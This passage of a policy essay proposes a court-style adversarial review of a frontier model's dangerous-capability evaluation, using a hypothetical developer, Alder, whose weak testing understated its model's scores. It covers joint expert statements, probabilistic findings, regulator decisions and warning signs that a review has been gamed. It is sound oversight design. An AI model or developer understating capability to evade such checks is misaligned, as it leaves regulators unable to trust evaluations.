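English civil courts often tell opposing experts to meet before a trial and write a joint statement. Under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction on experts, the statement covers what they agree on, what they disagree on and why, and what might resolve the disagreement. The parties' lawyers normally don't attend the meeting, and the experts don't need the parties' permission to sign. An expert who significantly changes an opinion must explain why. St John's Chambers' *Part 35 and the Experts' Joint Statement* (2019) adds that nobody may instruct an expert to withhold or postpone agreement.

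In the specialist court for technology and construction disputes, experts usually meet before they exchange reports. Rix, in *Preliminary (pre-report) experts' meetings*, explains that this lets them speak without worrying about departing from what they have already written. Alder has already filed its case, but the opposing team can wait until after the meeting to write its own.

English experts must not act as advocates, whereas an opposing team exists to argue. The review deals with this by changing the team's role on day 31. Until then its members look for evidence against the finding, and from then on they sign only what they personally believe. This is part of their joint statement:

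| Point | Alder's experts | Opposing team's experts | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model solved 21 of 50 tasks with the new tools | Agree | Agree | Nothing further needed |
| An ordinary engineer could build those tools in a month | Unsure | Agree | Ask two engineers who have not seen them to try |
| An attacker could make ten attempts | Disagree, because real laboratory work is slow and costly | Agree, for an attacker with money | Evidence about past programmes |
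| Fixing cheese predicts fixing dangerous work | Partly agree | Partly agree | A study comparing the two skills, in a secure laboratory |

The hearing uses concurrent expert evidence, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. Experts from both sides give evidence together, and a judge takes them through the issues one at a time, asking each expert for a view and inviting them to question one another. The parties' representatives then ask questions, and the judge may sum up each position and ask the experts to correct the summary. Lord Justice Jackson's lecture *Concurrent Expert Evidence* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2016) traces the practice to Australia's Competition Tribunal. English courts tested it in Manchester from 2010 and wrote it into their rules in 2013.

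Concurrent expert evidence, or hot-tubbing, can save a lot of time in court. In a family case about a disabled child, three experts who might have taken two days finished within four hours, according to a judgment quoted in the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation Since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016). The effect on cost is less clear. Hill Dickinson's *Hot tubbing costs saving tool* reports that 45% of the experts surveyed thought hot-tubbing had saved the parties money and 35% thought it had not. Judges said it shortened trials but lengthened their own preparation.

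The number of experts matters too. Thomson Reuters' *Jackson LJ Gives Speech on Hot-Tubbing* describes a large Australian case in which the judge decided that six competition experts were too many. In a later dispute between Apple and Samsung, another judge handled far more experts by hearing one discipline at a time. Alder's hearing has four experts, which should be manageable.

The judges will consider an objection only if it comes with something they can check on its own, such as a test run or a faulty line of code. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule to test AI models on mathematics that people may be unable to check in full. A model criticising an answer had to identify a specific fault, and a panel of other models ruled on it, passing disputed claims to people. An answer that survived could still be wrong, because the critics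 might have missed a mistake. The judges therefore rule each objection upheld, rejected or unresolved, and do not treat a rejected objection as proof that Alder is right.

At the hearing, the senior scientist from Alder concedes that popular public software already lets a model test its own work before submitting it. That resolves the second point in the joint statement. The experts still disagree about how many attempts an attacker could make.

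### The judges' finding

The judges publish this finding on day 40:

> We considered whether Alder 4, in the version filed on day 1 and without its safeguards, can solve at least half of all such dairy tasks within ten attempts each, using tools that a competent engineer could build in a month. The model solved 21 of 50 tasks, and its true rate probably lies between 29% and 56%. We give little weight to Alder's earlier score of 12, which reflects weaker tools and fewer attempts. The evidence does not support Alder's conclusion that the model is below the threshold, and it does not show that the model has reached it. We think the model is probably below the threshold, with a 15% chance that it has reached it (reasonable range 10% to 25%). We make no finding on how well these tasks predict success in dangerous laboratory work. Both sides think the skills overlap, but nobody has measured by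 how much. This finding covers only the version filed on day 1. Two judges dissent and would have found the model below the threshold, because a person with a failed experiment can rarely afford ten attempts, and with the opposing team's tools the model solved only 15 tasks at the first attempt. The other five judges reply that both sides agreed to ten attempts before they saw any results, and that an attacker with money could try several corrections at once.

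The 15% in the third paragraph starts from a calculation. If every true rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, a score of 21 out of 50 would leave a 13% chance that the true rate is 50% or higher. The judges raise this to 15% because somebody may build better tools. The same calculation for Alder's 12 out of 50 gives about 0.01%, so a weak test can look extremely convincing.

The dissent is useful to a regulator because the two judges accept all the measurements and disagree with the majority only about which attackers to plan for. 15 out of 50 would have met the agreed mark for a below-threshold finding. A regulator that shares the dissenters' view of attackers can say so publicly and change the number of attempts for the next review.

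### From the finding to a decision

The regulator must accept the finding on the facts or publish its reasons for rejecting it, but the regulator decides what to do in response. In this example it considers a missed danger 20 times as bad as a needless safeguard, so its cut-off is a 4.8% probability that the model has reached the threshold. The judges' whole range is above that, so Alder has to treat the model as having reached the threshold, and on day 43 it releases the model to verified customers only. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) mentions the same restriction as a possible company response when a model crosses a lower-priority threshold.

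Where no law gives a regulator this power, the finding can only inform people. Alder could still release the model to everyone, but California's ban on misleading statements would make it unwise for Alder to keep quoting its 12 out of 50 without mentioning the 21.

Alder can also ask for a larger test. If the model's true rate is 42%, another 50 tasks would probably leave the question open again. With 400 new tasks, a score of 180 or lower would exclude a true rate of 50%, and a model with a true rate of 42% would score that low about nine times in ten. The judges should count only the new tasks, since otherwise they would use the old results twice. If either side had expected a score near the threshold, starting with 400 tasks would have been better.

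### A change to the model, or an urgent release

Suppose Alder changes the model on day 20. STREAM asks developers that test one version and release another to estimate the difference in ability, but that would leave Alder judging its own change, so in this review the referee decides within two days whether to repeat the tests. If Alder has only changed how the model refuses requests, the review continues, because the team is testing a version without safeguards. If Alder has trained the model further in science, coding or the use of tools, the team runs all 50 tasks again on the new version. This takes about five days, because the team already has its tools, and delays the release by the same amount. Alder can avoid the delay by releasing the version it originally filed. After a second such change, the referee closes the review and Alder has to start again, so that developers can't wear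 the team out with updates.

Some releases can't wait six weeks, for example if a new model can repair a security flaw that attackers are already using. (A competitor's launch would not count.) The regulator could then use a ten-day procedure:

1. On day 1 the developer files its results and explains what harm a delay would do. The referee accepts or refuses the urgent route the same day.
2. From day 2 to day 6, two counter-experts run 50 new tasks with tools saved from earlier reviews.
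3. On day 7 the experts sign a joint statement, and on day 8 three judges question them by video.
4. The judges publish a provisional finding on day 9, and the regulator decides on day 10.
5. A full review begins at once, and the provisional finding expires after 45 days.

A quick test will probably reveal less of the model's ability, so it needs a stricter limit. In Alder's case, the opposing team's extra work added nine tasks to the score. Subtracting nine from the usual limit of 18 means a model would pass only if it solved nine tasks or fewer, so Alder's original score of 12 would have failed. One review is weak evidence for an allowance of nine, and the regulator should adjust it as more reviews finish. The urgent route should also be closed to models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

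### Signs that a review has failed

One of these signs may have an innocent explanation. Two or three together would justify a new review by different people.

| Warning sign | What has probably gone wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The pass mark changed after the results came in | Somebody fitted the rule to the answer | The signed test agreement |
| A side can't name any result that would change its mind | It is defending a position and not testing a claim | The predictions given to the referee |
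| The opposing team found nothing, using the developer's own tools and tasks | It repeated the developer's mistakes | The log of test runs |
| The team made many objections but demonstrated none | It is raising false alarms | How many objections the judges upheld |
| The joint statement contains no agreement, even on the scores | The experts are following instructions | Drafts, and private interviews with the experts |
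| The finding averages a weak test with a strong one | The judges have diluted the better evidence | Each result separately |
| The finding says only that danger is "not shown" or "cannot be ruled out" | The judges have avoided giving an estimate | Whether it includes a probability and a range |
| The judges never dissent in review after review | The panel is too alike, or members feel unable to object | How the regulator chose them, and their private views |
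| The released version differs from the tested one | The finding covers a model that nobody is using | Version records |
| The finding came out after the release | The review could not have affected the decision | The filing date, and who caused the delay |
| The regulator relied on a reason the judges never considered | Nobody tested the real basis for the decision | The questions that the regulator gave the judges |
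| Most developers use the urgent route | The exception has become the normal procedure | The harm that each developer said a delay would cause |
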